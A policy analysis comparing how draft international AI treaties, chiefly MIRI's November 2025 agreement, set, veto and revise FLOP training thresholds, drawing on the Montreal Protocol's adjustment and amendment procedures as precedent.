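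Lack of evidence shouldn't delay the Council, because Article X requires the Technical Body to give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates. Other parties may get only a summary of the test results.

### The emergency route

Article III also lets the Director-General change a FLOP threshold immediately if inaction would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, and either member can block approval. In the example above, the Director-General could cut the limit to 10^23 FLOP on the day of an alarming test result. If China then approved the cut and the United States did not, the limit would return to 10^24 FLOP after thirty days.

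The power covers any time-sensitive change, not only reductions. The condition about security risk suggests that the power is meant for lowering limits, but a Director-General could also use it to raise one, for example so that a member could quickly train a model to defend against cyberattacks. A month at a higher limit could do lasting damage, because a model trained in that time would still exist after the old limit returned. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform about 10^26 FLOP in thirty days, a hundred times the Strict Threshold.

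It is also unclear whether a Council member can veto an emergency change during the thirty days. Each member can veto decisions of the Technical Body, which the Director-General heads, but under Article III emergency changes remain in effect for thirty days. If the veto applied from the first day, the emergency power would be of little use. If it didn't, the Director-General could perhaps make the same change again each time it expired, because the draft does not forbid it. A Director-General who did so would be unlikely to get a second term, since reappointment needs the agreement of both governments.

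Giving one official this power calls for caution. Article II treats unauthorised AI development beyond the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, and Article XII allows other parties to respond with sanctions and, in the last resort, with cyber or military operations. The draft makes no exception for runs already under way, so a company's lawful training run could become a violation within a day.

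If monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour, the Technical Body may also take the milder step of pausing a run, or a whole class of runs, until it judges them safe to continue. Article IV sets no thirty-day limit on the pause. Pausing every run above 10^23 FLOP would have much the same effect as lowering the Strict Threshold, although a Council member could presumably veto such a pause too.

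### The version published with the book

The draft treaty on the book's website gives no state a veto over the thresholds. It creates an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference of all the parties, an Executive Council larger than the later draft's, and a Technical Secretariat that does the work of the later draft's Technical Body.

| | Book version | November 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
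| Executive Council | Fifteen members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first |
| Ordinary change to a threshold | The Secretariat proposes and a Council majority decides | The Technical Body proposes and either Council member can veto |
| Emergency change | Lapses after thirty days unless a Council majority approves | Lapses after thirty days unless both Council members approve |
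| Exemption for a kind of training, such as medical AI | Two-thirds of the Council must agree | The Technical Body decides and either Council member can veto |
| Amendment of the main text | Every party must accept it; if the Council recommends it, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days | The Council decides by consensus |

In the book version, *Article XIV* clearly requires a positive vote for an ordinary change. The Council looks for consensus for 24 hours and then decides by a majority of the members present and voting. Ten members make a quorum, so six states could change the limit against the wishes of both the United States and China.

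That makes the limit easier to lower, and just as easy to raise. Raising it for everyone takes fewer votes than exempting medical models, which requires two-thirds of the Council. If the drafters meant the limit to be hard to relax, raising it should take more votes than granting an exemption.

Moving the figures into an annex would slow down revision under the book's rules. The Council can change a definition in the main text within days, but it can only recommend changes to an annex. The conference of the parties makes those changes, so a new figure would have to wait for the conference's yearly meeting or a special session.

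By November, the drafters had given up majority voting. Scher and colleagues argue that power over the agreement should reflect the United States' and China's lead in AI, and that the agreement will be most responsive if few parties have to approve a change. The first argument is strong. Neither country is likely to let six others set limits on its AI industry, and one that lost a vote could withdraw on twelve months' notice, though it would have to give up its large chip clusters or make them inoperable. The second argument holds only while the two governments agree, because either could block a change alone. When they do agree, they could settle on a number faster than fifteen states could. Scher and colleagues expect that other powerful states may join the Council, and each would also have a veto.

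### Whether consensus keeps the limits tight

The drafters claim that the consensus rule makes the agreement resilient to short-term pressure to relax its thresholds. The rule does prevent either side from openly relaxing them alone. If American companies lobby for a limit of 10^25 FLOP, China can refuse, and the United States can likewise block a change sought by Chinese companies.

But the veto blocks reductions as well as increases, and a fixed limit becomes looser as algorithms improve. A state that wants a looser limit can therefore get one by vetoing every cut. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP permits, after a little over four years, what a limit of 10^26 would have permitted at the start. A government that proposed raising the limit a hundredfold would face a public argument, whereas one that refused a cut could say it was waiting for better data.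 The emergency power offers little protection, because each cut lasts only a month without the blocking state's consent.

A frozen threshold would do less harm for runs between the Monitored and Strict Thresholds, because inspectors from both countries have to approve each one. If China vetoed lowering the Strict Threshold, the United States could still refuse to approve a Chinese run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP. China could retaliate against American runs, but the deadlock would reduce training.

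Below 10^22 FLOP, neither state has that safeguard. After the same four years of threefold annual progress, a run that nobody has to report would give the capability that took 10^24 FLOP on the agreement's first day, and sixteen H100s could complete it in a week. Lowering the Monitored Threshold is therefore most important, but one state alone can block it.

### The ban on algorithmic research

MIRI proposes to stop AI algorithms from improving. Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on decentralised training and better AI chips. The Technical Body classifies this research as either controlled, which governments monitor, or prohibited, which they must prevent.

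The November version adds a list of approved techniques. Runs above the Monitored Threshold may use only these, and inspectors check the training code for compliance. MIRI expects the list to consist of methods that existed before the agreement, so a newer method in a company's code would be evidence of illegal research. If the research ban worked perfectly, gains in algorithmic efficiency would stop and would no longer make the thresholds out of date.

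Deadlock has a better effect on the list than on the thresholds, because a technique remains forbidden until the Technical Body adds it to the list. A state that vetoes additions therefore keeps the rules strict. For new methods in runs above 10^22 FLOP, requiring consensus does protect against relaxation, as the drafters claim.

Below that level, nobody checks the code, and researchers can learn a good deal about algorithms with far less compute. Patel and Han's largest runs, for example, used a thousandth of the Monitored Threshold. Researchers running small illegal experiments would probably miss some ideas that help mainly at large scale, but they would still find some good ones.

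Governments would have to keep track of researchers to stop small experiments. MIRI puts the number of people with the relevant skills in the thousands or tens of thousands. The draft provides for interviews, checks on where former AI researchers work, and protection for whistleblowers. MIRI admits that intelligence agencies could easily miss a project on a different approach to AI, which might need only a few people and ordinary hardware. It also warned that the research ban would be harder to verify once many people had AI systems that could do the research themselves, and thought it plausible that such systems would exist within a couple of years. Because the agreement lets people keep using existing models, it would have to take effect before many people had such systems.

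Better data, the larger source of gains in Patel and Han's experiments, may be harder to ban than better algorithms. Article II includes data curation and data generation among the methods used to create leading models, so the list could cover them. A developer could still use an approved technique to produce a better data set. Companies have to show officials their training data, but the officials would have to decide whether the data was too good to allow.

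The ban also does not cover progress made before it begins. If the list includes every method that exists when the agreement takes effect, the thresholds must be safe with those methods. The drafters chose 10^24 FLOP with 2025 algorithms in mind, so negotiators would need to reconsider that initial threshold as well as the procedure for changing it.

MIRI accepts that some progress may continue despite the ban, so officials would keep testing new models. Even slow progress adds up over a halt that MIRI says could last decades. If efficiency grew by 10 per cent a year, it would rise nearly sevenfold in twenty years. At 30 per cent a year, it would rise 190-fold, and the thresholds would have to fall by the same factor to hold capability steady. The research ban would give the two governments more time between revisions, but they would still have to agree on each one.

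They would also have to agree on changes to the research ban. If researchers found a promising approach that the restricted categories didn't cover well, the Technical Body would need to extend those categories, and either state could veto the extension. A government that wanted looser limits could therefore block both a lower threshold and the research restrictions meant to make one unnecessary.

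## Other draft treaties and what they say about revising the number

Two years before MIRI released its agreement, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a much shorter Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence with the same limit of 10^24 FLOP. The parties would review that limit every year, but the draft leaves out most of the rules they would need for changing it. Several later proposals name a body to revise the threshold but don't explain how it would decide.

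### The Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence

Article II sets two thresholds. States must prohibit all AI systems above the Moratorium Threshold, initially 10^24 FLOP. They must regulate developers of systems between that and the Danger Threshold, initially 10^21 FLOP, for example by requiring risk assessments and outside audits. A keen hobbyist could reach the Danger Threshold by running a single H100 at 40 per cent utilisation for 29 days, at a rental cost of about $1,250.

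Under Article III, the parties meet in Geneva one year after the treaty enters into force, and at least once a year after that, to review the Moratorium Threshold. Article X adds that the yearly conference should discuss possible changes to both thresholds. The draft notes that dangerous systems will need less compute over time, as algorithms and ways of prompting finished models improve. Miotti's summary concludes that the thresholds will have to be lowered, but Article III uses the word "updated", which would allow a change in either direction.

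Suppose that algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year and that the third annual conference considers cutting the limit to 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP. Ten of the twelve parties support the cut and two oppose it. The draft has no voting rule and no article on amendment, so nobody knows whether ten votes are enough. It also doesn't specify when a new limit takes effect or what applies until then.

General treaty law would have to fill these gaps. If the ten states adopted the cut as a formal amendment, the two opponents would keep the old limit. The ten could argue that they don't need an amendment, because Article II only sets the starting thresholds and Article III is written on the assumption that they will change. The Vienna Convention allows a later agreement to guide how a treaty is applied, but only if all the parties agree, so the two opponents could still block it. The old number is therefore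 the fallback, although the treaty contains no rule to that effect.

In Article VI, the parties promise to negotiate in good faith to create an international agency, which would then adjust both thresholds. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar promise to negotiate on disarmament, and the nuclear powers that joined it still have their weapons more than fifty years later. Even if the parties did create the agency, they would have to settle how it makes decisions and whether a government could object to them. The draft does specify that the agency may lift the moratorium after acquiring compelling evidence that it can safely build human-level AI and superintelligence.

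The agency would thus do research on powerful AI while also setting the limit for everyone else. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) goes further. It would let a Multinational AGI Consortium set and update the moratorium threshold, and would allow only the consortium to develop AI above that threshold. Each time the consortium lowered the threshold, its monopoly would cover more of the field. A government that suspected its motives would have a legitimate reason to dispute the number, which is a good argument for having one body set the threshold and another develop AI above it.

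Article II bans developing, possessing or using AI systems above the limit. Lowering the number would therefore outlaw models that people were already using, whereas MIRI's agreement leaves existing models in use. In principle, this deals with dangerous models trained before a cut, but it also makes each cut harder to agree on. A company that had lawfully trained a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP would lose it if the limit fell to 10^23, so it would lobby its government to refuse.

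The counting rule also needs correcting. Article I defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers do most of their training with 16-bit or smaller numbers. Read literally, this definition would exclude most of the computation in a modern training run. The parties would presumably want to correct this at their first conference, but Article III provides only for updating the definitions of the two thresholds.

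The draft has one protection against an outdated number. Article II separately bans human-level AI, superintelligence and other highly dangerous systems, however little compute they take, so staying under 10^24 FLOP would not be a defense. But a dangerous capability may be discovered only after training, so the ban is better suited to punishing violations than to preventing them.

A state that dislikes a new limit can leave the treaty with six months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The treaty enters into force 60 days after a second state ratifies it, so the first conferences might include only a few governments. Major AI powers that joined later would have to accept a number that others had chosen, or reopen the question with no agreed procedure for settling it.

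### Two proposals with a limit of 10^27 FLOP

*A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, 2024) is a more ambitious plan, which aims to protect humanity from extinction by AI for at least 20 years. Koopmanschap and Barten list the thresholds in its 2025 edition as 10^27 FLOP for a ban and 10^25 FLOP for a licence. The ban therefore starts a thousand times higher than in the 2023 treaty. The plan also limits processing speed, requiring a licence above 10^17 FLOP per second and setting a ban above 10^19, which is about what 10,000 H100s can do at full speed. If the speed limit applies to training clusters, a developer at that limit would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP. The speed limit would then restrict most training runs before the ban on total compute did, and the parties would need to keep both up to date.

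If efficiency grew only 2.1-fold a year, the low estimate from Gundlach and colleagues, training that needs 10^27 FLOP at the start would need about 4 × 10^20 twenty years later. An extrapolation this long is not a forecast, but it suggests that the procedure for changing the number would soon matter more than the opening figure. The plan's rule on modifying finished models should age better. Koopmanschap and Barten note that such a change requires a licence if it makes the model more capable, whatever the amount of compute.

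*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) starts from the same limit of 10^27 FLOP, which was more than any training run had used at the time. It also limits an AI system's operating speed to 10^20 FLOP per second. Both limits are "adjustable as appropriate". Developers would have to report models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second.

Aguirre uses an unusually broad count of compute. It covers the computation behind each output of a model, including data preparation, training and producing the answer. For a distilled model, it also includes the compute that went into the stronger model. This would close the loophole that distillation opens in an ordinary training threshold, provided inspectors could trace the data.

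In Aguirre's example, the United States first asks companies to stop any new training run above the limit and urges other countries to do the same. It may lift its pause if those countries refuse. The United States, China and any other countries able to make advanced chips then negotiate an agreement and create an international agency. The agency agrees on the limits "via discussion with the signatories", and they become law in each country. The agency can lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if that is safe, which Aguirre suggests might mean provable guarantees of safety.

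The proposal calls for discussion but sets no voting rule or timetable for revisions. It also leaves unclear whether the agency needs the signatories' consent for each later change. Aguirre's safety standards prohibit systems above the limit until there is an international agreement to lift it, so increases apparently do need agreement. If the agency could lower the limit alone, a government that wanted looser rules could not block a reduction. That would avoid the main weakness of MIRI's consensus rule, but the United States and China would have to trust the agency with a power that either can veto under MIRI's draft.

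Aguirre's essay cites a study finding that the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the compute needed to match a system trained at the limit would fall a hundredfold in five years. Aguirre accepts that a compute limit wouldn't be useful for very long if the most capable systems followed the same trend. Governments might then have to regulate capability or risk directly.

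### Leaving the number to experts

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on chips that would let governments stop training above a threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten list its limit as 10^25 FLOP. The paper gives that figure as an example of the ceilings in regulatory proposals, which trigger closer scrutiny when crossed, so it would be a mistake to treat 10^25 as a carefully chosen limit for a ban.

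Al Ramiah and colleagues say more about how to choose the next number. They propose regularly convening a panel of experts and giving regulators the power to act quickly. The panel would run a broad set of capability tests and adjust the threshold whenever a model reached a given score with less compute than the previous best. For example, if a score that once took 10^25 FLOP now took 4 × 10^24, the panel could lower the limit by a factor of 2.5. They want a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise, and they leave the choice of tests to further research.

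This comes close to indexing the limit to a measured rate of progress, and it would need careful rules about which models count. If the panel counted only the compute used to train a distilled model itself, it might call for a ten-thousandfold cut in the limit, even though nobody could have built that model without first training the larger one it was distilled from. Developers would also have an incentive to hide efficient models, or to make them do badly on the tests, if good scores lowered the limit for everyone.

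The proposal leaves open how the panel would settle a disagreement and whether governments could overrule it. The proposed hardware controls could affect what happens in a deadlock. One option is to give each chip a licence for a limited number of operations, after which the chip stops or slows down until an authority renews the licence. If renewal required a current agreement on the threshold, a failure to agree would stop large training runs. If renewal were automatic, which Al Ramiah and colleagues allow under normal conditions, training could continue under the old threshold.

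*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) leaves both setting and revising the threshold to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The institutes would also decide how to count compute and could add other measures. Developers of models above the threshold would have to pass audits, and governments would pause a model's development if the institutes found the risk unacceptable. A threshold set somewhat too low would therefore mostly waste time and money, while one set too high could let a dangerous model go unaudited.

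Experts in several national institutes may well revise a technical number faster than a diplomatic conference would. But they work for governments, and Scholefield and colleagues don't explain what happens if the American and Chinese institutes want different thresholds. Their treaty would be effective only with both countries, yet their early 2025 list of countries with such institutes does not include China. A treaty that left the number to these institutes would first have to settle which ones belong to the network, and then how they vote.

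Scholefield and colleagues review earlier proposals with widely differing initial thresholds. Bilge, who also worked on *A Narrow Path*, proposed 10^23 FLOP in a separate draft treaty, Trager and colleagues suggested 10^24, and the campaign group PauseAI chose 10^25. If progress is threefold a year, the hundredfold gap between the lowest and highest figures is equivalent to about four years of delay in revising the threshold. Most of the proposers expect periodic revision. Scholefield and colleagues report that Heim and Koessler thought revision might be necessary every couple of months, which would be very hard to combine with yearly conferences.

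The table compares the revision rules, with MIRI's agreement for reference. "Open" means that the provisions on revising the threshold leave the point unsettled.

| Proposal | Opening number | Who may change it | Vote | How often | Direction | Without agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's November 2025 agreement | 10^24 FLOP (ban), 10^22 (monitoring) | Technical Body, subject to the Executive Council | The United States or China can block | At any time | Either | Old number stays; an emergency change lapses after thirty days |
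| Miotti | 10^24 FLOP (ban), 10^21 (regulation) | A future agency; the conference reviews | Open | Review at least yearly | Mainly down; the ban may be lifted | Open |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP and 10^20 FLOP per second (ban) | International agency, in discussion with the signatories | Open | Open | Either | Ban above the limit continues |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP, as an example | Expert panel and regulators | Open | Regularly | Down as efficiency improves | Open |
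| Scholefield and colleagues | None | AI safety institutes | Open | Open | Open | Open |

### Conditions for raising the limit

Most of these drafters focus on lowering the threshold, but Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks when the parties should raise it. Finke assumes a cap on training compute agreed by China and the members of NATO, and calls any condition for increasing that cap a relaxation condition. A large enough increase would effectively end the agreement.

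Finke surveyed arms-control agreements from the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, as well as the Paris Agreement on climate change and the treaties protecting the ozone layer. None of them defines when the whole treaty should end because it has achieved its purpose. They mainly deal with a state that wants to leave early. The naval treaty resembles a compute cap because it set numerical limits on a military technology, including limits on the displacement of warships. Any party could end it with two years' notice, as Japan did in the 1930s. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear forces, had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. The parties used the extension, but Russia suspended its participation before the treaty expired.

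Finke ranks four criteria for judging possible conditions. The most important is accuracy, meaning that a condition should reflect whether the risk has fallen, even if companies or governments try to manipulate it. Second, the condition should leave states enough sovereignty that they are willing to stay in the agreement. Third, the parties should be able to verify that they have met it. Fourth, there should be some successful precedent.

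These criteria conflict. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but the date arrives whether or not AI has become safer, and companies can spend the last months preparing to resume. An absence of serious AI incidents is also fairly easy to check. However, models below the cap may cause no incidents even if larger ones would, and somebody who wanted to keep the cap could stage an incident. Progress in preparedness, which includes safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI, is the only type of condition Finke rates highly for accuracy. But experts don't agree on how much progress would be enough.

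Finke therefore recommends putting off the choice. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose relaxation conditions covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would have to agree on them, so the organisation couldn't impose conditions that were too strict or too lax. If they failed to agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which a large AI data centre has been built so far. Finke includes the withdrawal option mainly in case a country outside the agreement starts to catch up.

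The five-year limit probably makes the agreement easier to sign, but it also lets a government that wants to end the cap reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension. Finke suggests that the parties could name a smaller group of states whose consent would be enough, which would reduce the number of governments able to do this.

The recommendation also does little to stop the cap from loosening as training becomes more efficient, which requires no decision by the parties. Finke acknowledges that AI would keep improving under a fixed cap. If efficiency tripled every year, by the end of the five years the same cap would allow training equivalent to 243 times as much compute as at the start, while the parties might still be negotiating strict conditions for a tenfold increase. A treaty with relaxation conditions would need a separate procedure for lowering the cap during the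 first five years. Otherwise, the conditions would restrict increases in the number but not in the capability of the AI that could be trained under it.

### Pacing rules from August 2026

After the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, members of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the effects of advanced AI, published *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), on slowing AI development in the United States. They describe their recommendations as tentative but also promising for an international agreement. Three of their four options would restrict something other than the size of a training run, and the fourth is a temporary halt to improving the most capable models.

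One option is to regulate how companies divide their computing capacity. For example, a company might have to use at least 70 per cent to run models for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research whose code and results it publishes, with limited exceptions. That would leave 5 per cent for everything else. As algorithms improved, companies could do more with that 5 per cent, so the government would measure the capability of the leading models and adjust the percentages. An international version would face the same political difficulty as revising a FLOP threshold, because somebody would still need the power to change the percentages in response to the measurements.

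Another option, which needs fewer decisions, is to let companies use a model to automate AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. A model finished in January would become available for this work in October, without a vote or a new number. The permitted level of capability would keep rising as newer models reached the required age, so the rule would suit a treaty meant to slow AI development but not one meant to hold capability below a fixed level. Inspectors would also need a clear definition of when training finishes, because companies often continue to improve models after releasing them.

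Lifland and colleagues would ideally limit risk directly, with independent assessors estimating the risk from each company. Their example is a maximum existential risk of 1 per cent a month, or about 11 per cent over a year for a company that stayed at the limit. Such a limit wouldn't go out of date as algorithms improved, because assessors would take the improvements into account. But the estimates would be subjective, which Lifland and colleagues admit makes the system more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government. In a treaty, rival states would have to agree on the estimates, which could be harder than agreeing on a number of operations.

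## The Montreal Protocol: changing numbers by majority vote

Most of the draft AI treaties do not specify how many states must agree to a new threshold. The 1987 Montreal Protocol has a full procedure for changing its numbers, which its parties have used since 1990. The protocol protects the ozone layer by limiting each country's production and consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, and of other chemicals that destroy ozone. Its 198 parties can change those limits by adjustment, without ratification.

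### How an adjustment works

Paragraph 9 of the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*, the current text of the article, sets out the procedure. Under Article 6, expert panels assess the science, environmental effects and available technology at least every four years. Based on these assessments, the parties may change the limits on production and consumption, as well as a substance's ozone-depleting potential. This potential determines how much a tonne of the substance counts towards a country's limit, so a tonne with a potential of 0.6 counts as 0.6 tonnes.

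The Secretariat must send a proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. At the meeting, the parties must make every effort to reach consensus. If those efforts fail, they may adopt the proposal by a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting, which must include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting.

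The UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty's official records, notifies every party of the result. The new number becomes binding on all of them six months later, unless the decision sets a different date. A country may adopt stricter rules at home, but it can't opt out of the adjustment.

### From votes weighted by consumption to separate majorities

The original voting rule, in the 1987 version of the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*, required two-thirds of the parties voting to support an adjustment, and those parties had to account for at least half of the total consumption of the controlled substances. Rich countries used most of the world's CFCs, so a few of them could block any change together, while developing countries had little influence beyond their number of votes.

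China and India had not yet joined, and the parties wanted them to. In London in June 1990, the parties created a fund to pay developing countries' costs. The Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment (1990)* replaced the consumption test with the separate majorities that apply today.

The effect of the new rule depends on who has joined. The present membership is roughly 150 developing countries and 48 others. If all of them vote, an adjustment needs 132 votes. Even if all 48 of the others vote yes, it needs 84 developing countries, more than half of them. The separate majority for developing countries therefore adds nothing when everyone votes. It mattered more in 1990, when fewer of them had joined. Today the other countries need the protection of their own separate majority, which lets 24 of them block a proposal that everyone else supports. Each country in that group has one vote, so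 the United States' vote counts the same as Iceland's.

Changing the voting rule required an amendment, which bound only the states that ratified it. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) therefore prints the old and new rules together, with the old one in brackets. For some years, states that had ratified the amendment were under the new rule and the rest were under the old one, so a contested vote could have led to a dispute over which rule decided the result. An AI treaty would need to get its voting rule right at the start, because the rule would be harder to change than the compute threshold.

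The 1987 text also made loosening a limit harder than tightening one. It scheduled a 50 per cent cut in CFCs for 1998, which the parties could cancel only by a two-thirds vote, with those in favour accounting for two-thirds of total consumption. Tightening a limit also required a two-thirds vote, but those in favour had to account for only half of consumption.

### The change from 3.1 to 2.8 per cent

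In 1995 the parties adjusted the limit on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage than CFCs and had begun to replace them. The cap for each developed country came from a formula based on its consumption in 1989:

annual HCFC cap = 3.1% of 1989 CFC consumption + 1989 HCFC consumption

All quantities are in tonnes multiplied by ozone-depleting potential. A country that had consumed 100,000 tonnes of CFCs and 2,000 tonnes of HCFCs could use 5,100 tonnes of HCFCs a year.

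Delegates discussed the cap in Vienna in the week before the main meeting. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Preparatory Meeting for the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (1995), many wanted to cut the percentage to 2 and to end HCFC use in 2015 instead of 2030. Many others wanted no change. They argued that faster cuts would do little for the ozone layer, that alternatives might not be available for every use, and that industry needed clear signals to keep moving away from CFCs.

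The scientific panel's findings gave the opponents some support. The panel estimated that eliminating HCFCs by 2004 would reduce ozone loss over the next 50 years by 5 per cent, and that eliminating emissions of methyl bromide, a pesticide, by 2001 would reduce it by 13 per cent, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 7th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1995).

On 4 December, the day before the main meeting opened, the Ozone Secretariat's *Draft decisions forwarded by the Preparatory Meeting* (1995) still had text on adjustments in square brackets, which mark wording that delegates have not agreed. A working group chaired by John Whitelaw of Australia continued the negotiations and reported to a smaller group around the meeting's president, whose job was to settle whatever remained. On 7 December the parties adopted 2.8 per cent. This would lower the cap for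 the country in the example by about 6 per cent, to 4,800 tonnes. Those who had wanted 2 per cent got a little over a quarter of the cut they asked for. The final phase-out date stayed at 2030.

In *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1995), the Parties to the Protocol made the legal change simply by replacing the words "three point one" with "two point eight". The notice went out on 5 February 1996, and the new figure took effect for all parties on 5 August, eight months after the meeting.

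Including the six months' notice before the meeting, an adjustment on this timetable takes at least 14 months, which would be slow for a compute threshold. If algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, a number that was right when a state proposed it would be too high by a factor of 3.6 when it took effect, or by a factor of nearly 15 if efficiency grows tenfold a year. The parties could save most of the last eight months by making the decision effective at once, which Article 2 allows, but the six months' notice is fixed. An AI treaty would need a shorter notice period or would have to let states propose a number that allows for the delay.

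At the same meeting, the parties cut the ozone-depleting potential of methyl bromide from 0.7 to 0.6. They agreed on this number even though the scientific panel had said only that the true value was very unlikely to be below 0.3 or above 0.9. They also had little at stake, because each country's limit was a percentage of its own earlier use of methyl bromide, so the new value reduced the limit and the counted consumption by the same proportion. In a treaty that measured effective compute, the corresponding number would be the multiplier for algorithmic efficiency. Changing it would matter a great deal, because the threshold would be a fixed amount rather than a percentage of past use.

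### Seven rounds of adjustments

The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings.

| Meeting | Main changes |
|---|---|
| London, 1990 | End of CFCs by 2000 in developed countries, instead of a 50 per cent cut; end of most uses of halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End of CFCs brought forward to 1996 and of halons to 1994 |
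| Vienna, 1995 | Lower HCFC cap; end of methyl bromide by 2010 in developed countries; first limits on both for developing countries |
| Montreal, 1997 | End of methyl bromide brought forward to 2005 in developed countries and set for 2015 in developing ones |
| Beijing, 1999 | Falling limits on what developed countries could still produce to supply developing ones |
| Montreal, 2007 | End of HCFCs brought forward by about ten years, with small allowances for servicing existing equipment |
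| Quito, 2018 | Small HCFC exemptions for a few uses, such as servicing fire-protection equipment |

Six of the seven rounds mainly tightened the limits. The 2018 round loosened them slightly, so the procedure works in both directions.

The 2007 round was the most ambitious of the later ones, because it asked developing countries to give up HCFCs in which many had recently invested. The *Summary report, 17–21 September 2007* by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks, describes the parties' positions. Argentina and Brazil had jointly proposed a faster phase-out but stressed that it depended on funding. China pointed to the economic cost and a lack of alternative technologies. The United States wanted a decision at that meeting, partly because HCFCs also warm the climate. All 191 parties eventually agreed. The parties' *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol with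 regard to Annex C, Group I* required developing countries to first freeze their use at the average of their 2009 and 2010 levels. Because those years were still in the future, industries had time to adapt but also a reason to expand before the baseline was set. A compute treaty that based national limits on a future year would create the same incentive to build data centres.

### Whether the parties have ever voted

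The parties seem never to have voted on an adjustment or anything else. In July 2026 a vote looked possible, but the head of the Secretariat hoped to avoid one. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* notes that it would have been the first under the protocol.

That dispute was over seats on the committee that reviews compliance. The Eastern European countries had failed to agree on a candidate in November 2025, so the parties called an extraordinary meeting. They delayed the start by almost an hour for more talks, and the Eastern European group then nominated Azerbaijan. Uzbekistan put forward another candidate but supported Azerbaijan for the sake of consensus, and the parties approved Azerbaijan by acclamation. The prospect of a vote may well have helped the group agree.

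It is harder to show that the same pressure has produced an adjustment. A possible vote puts much more pressure on a few isolated opponents than on a large group. In 1995 many delegates were on each side of the HCFC question, so neither side could count on a two-thirds majority, and they settled on a modest cut. In 2005 the parties deferred a European Community proposal to adjust developing countries' schedule for methyl bromide. The parties have also preferred extra meetings to votes. When they could not agree on methyl bromide exemptions in 2003, they called the protocol's first extraordinary meeting.

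The habit continued at the November 2026 meeting in Kigali. The Ozone Secretariat reports that the parties adopted no decision on new atmospheric monitoring stations because they could not agree on the arrangements. They also put off measures against illegal trade until the following year.

The protocol is therefore weaker evidence for majority voting than its text suggests. Nobody knows how the United States or China would react to losing a vote on an adjustment, because neither has ever lost one. The right to vote probably makes it harder for one or two governments to hold out, but the parties have not used it in nearly forty years, so the protocol can't show that a major power would obey a limit it had voted against.

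### What needs an amendment

The parties can't add a new substance by adjustment. For that they need an amendment, which states must ratify. They have adopted five.

| Amendment | Main additions | Adoption | Entry into force | Ratifications by September 2007 | Ratifications in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | More CFCs and two solvents | 29 June 1990 | 10 August 1992 | 186 | 197 |
| Copenhagen | HCFCs and methyl bromide | 25 November 1992 | 14 June 1994 | 178 | 197 |
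| Montreal | Licences for imports and exports | 17 September 1997 | 10 November 1999 | 157 | 197 |
| Beijing | Bromochloromethane and limits on HCFC production | 3 December 1999 | 25 February 2002 | 132 | 197 |
| Kigali | Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) | 15 October 2016 | 1 January 2019 | – | 175 |

At their 1990 London meeting, the parties adopted an adjustment and an amendment on the same day, so the two can be compared directly. *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Parties to the Montreal Protocol, 1990) took effect for every party on 7 March 1991. The amendment took effect 17 months later, and by July 1993, three years after its adoption, only 65 parties had ratified it.

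Nearly all parties eventually ratify amendments. *Status of Ratification* (2014), a list from Taiwan's National Development Council, shows that all 197 parties at the time had ratified the four older amendments by December 2014. Trade rules encouraged them to ratify. Under the London Amendment, a state that has not accepted the controls on a substance counts as a non-party for trade in that substance. The parties later banned trade in methyl bromide with states that had not ratified the Copenhagen Amendment.

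The newest amendment took a long time to negotiate and ratify. It covers HFCs, which don't harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) records seven years of negotiations before the amendment was adopted. The Secretariat's *Status of ratification, acceptance or approval of the Kigali Amendment* (2025) gives the dates for the largest economies as June 2021 for China, September 2021 for India and October 2022 for the United States, which ratified six years after the agreement in Kigali.

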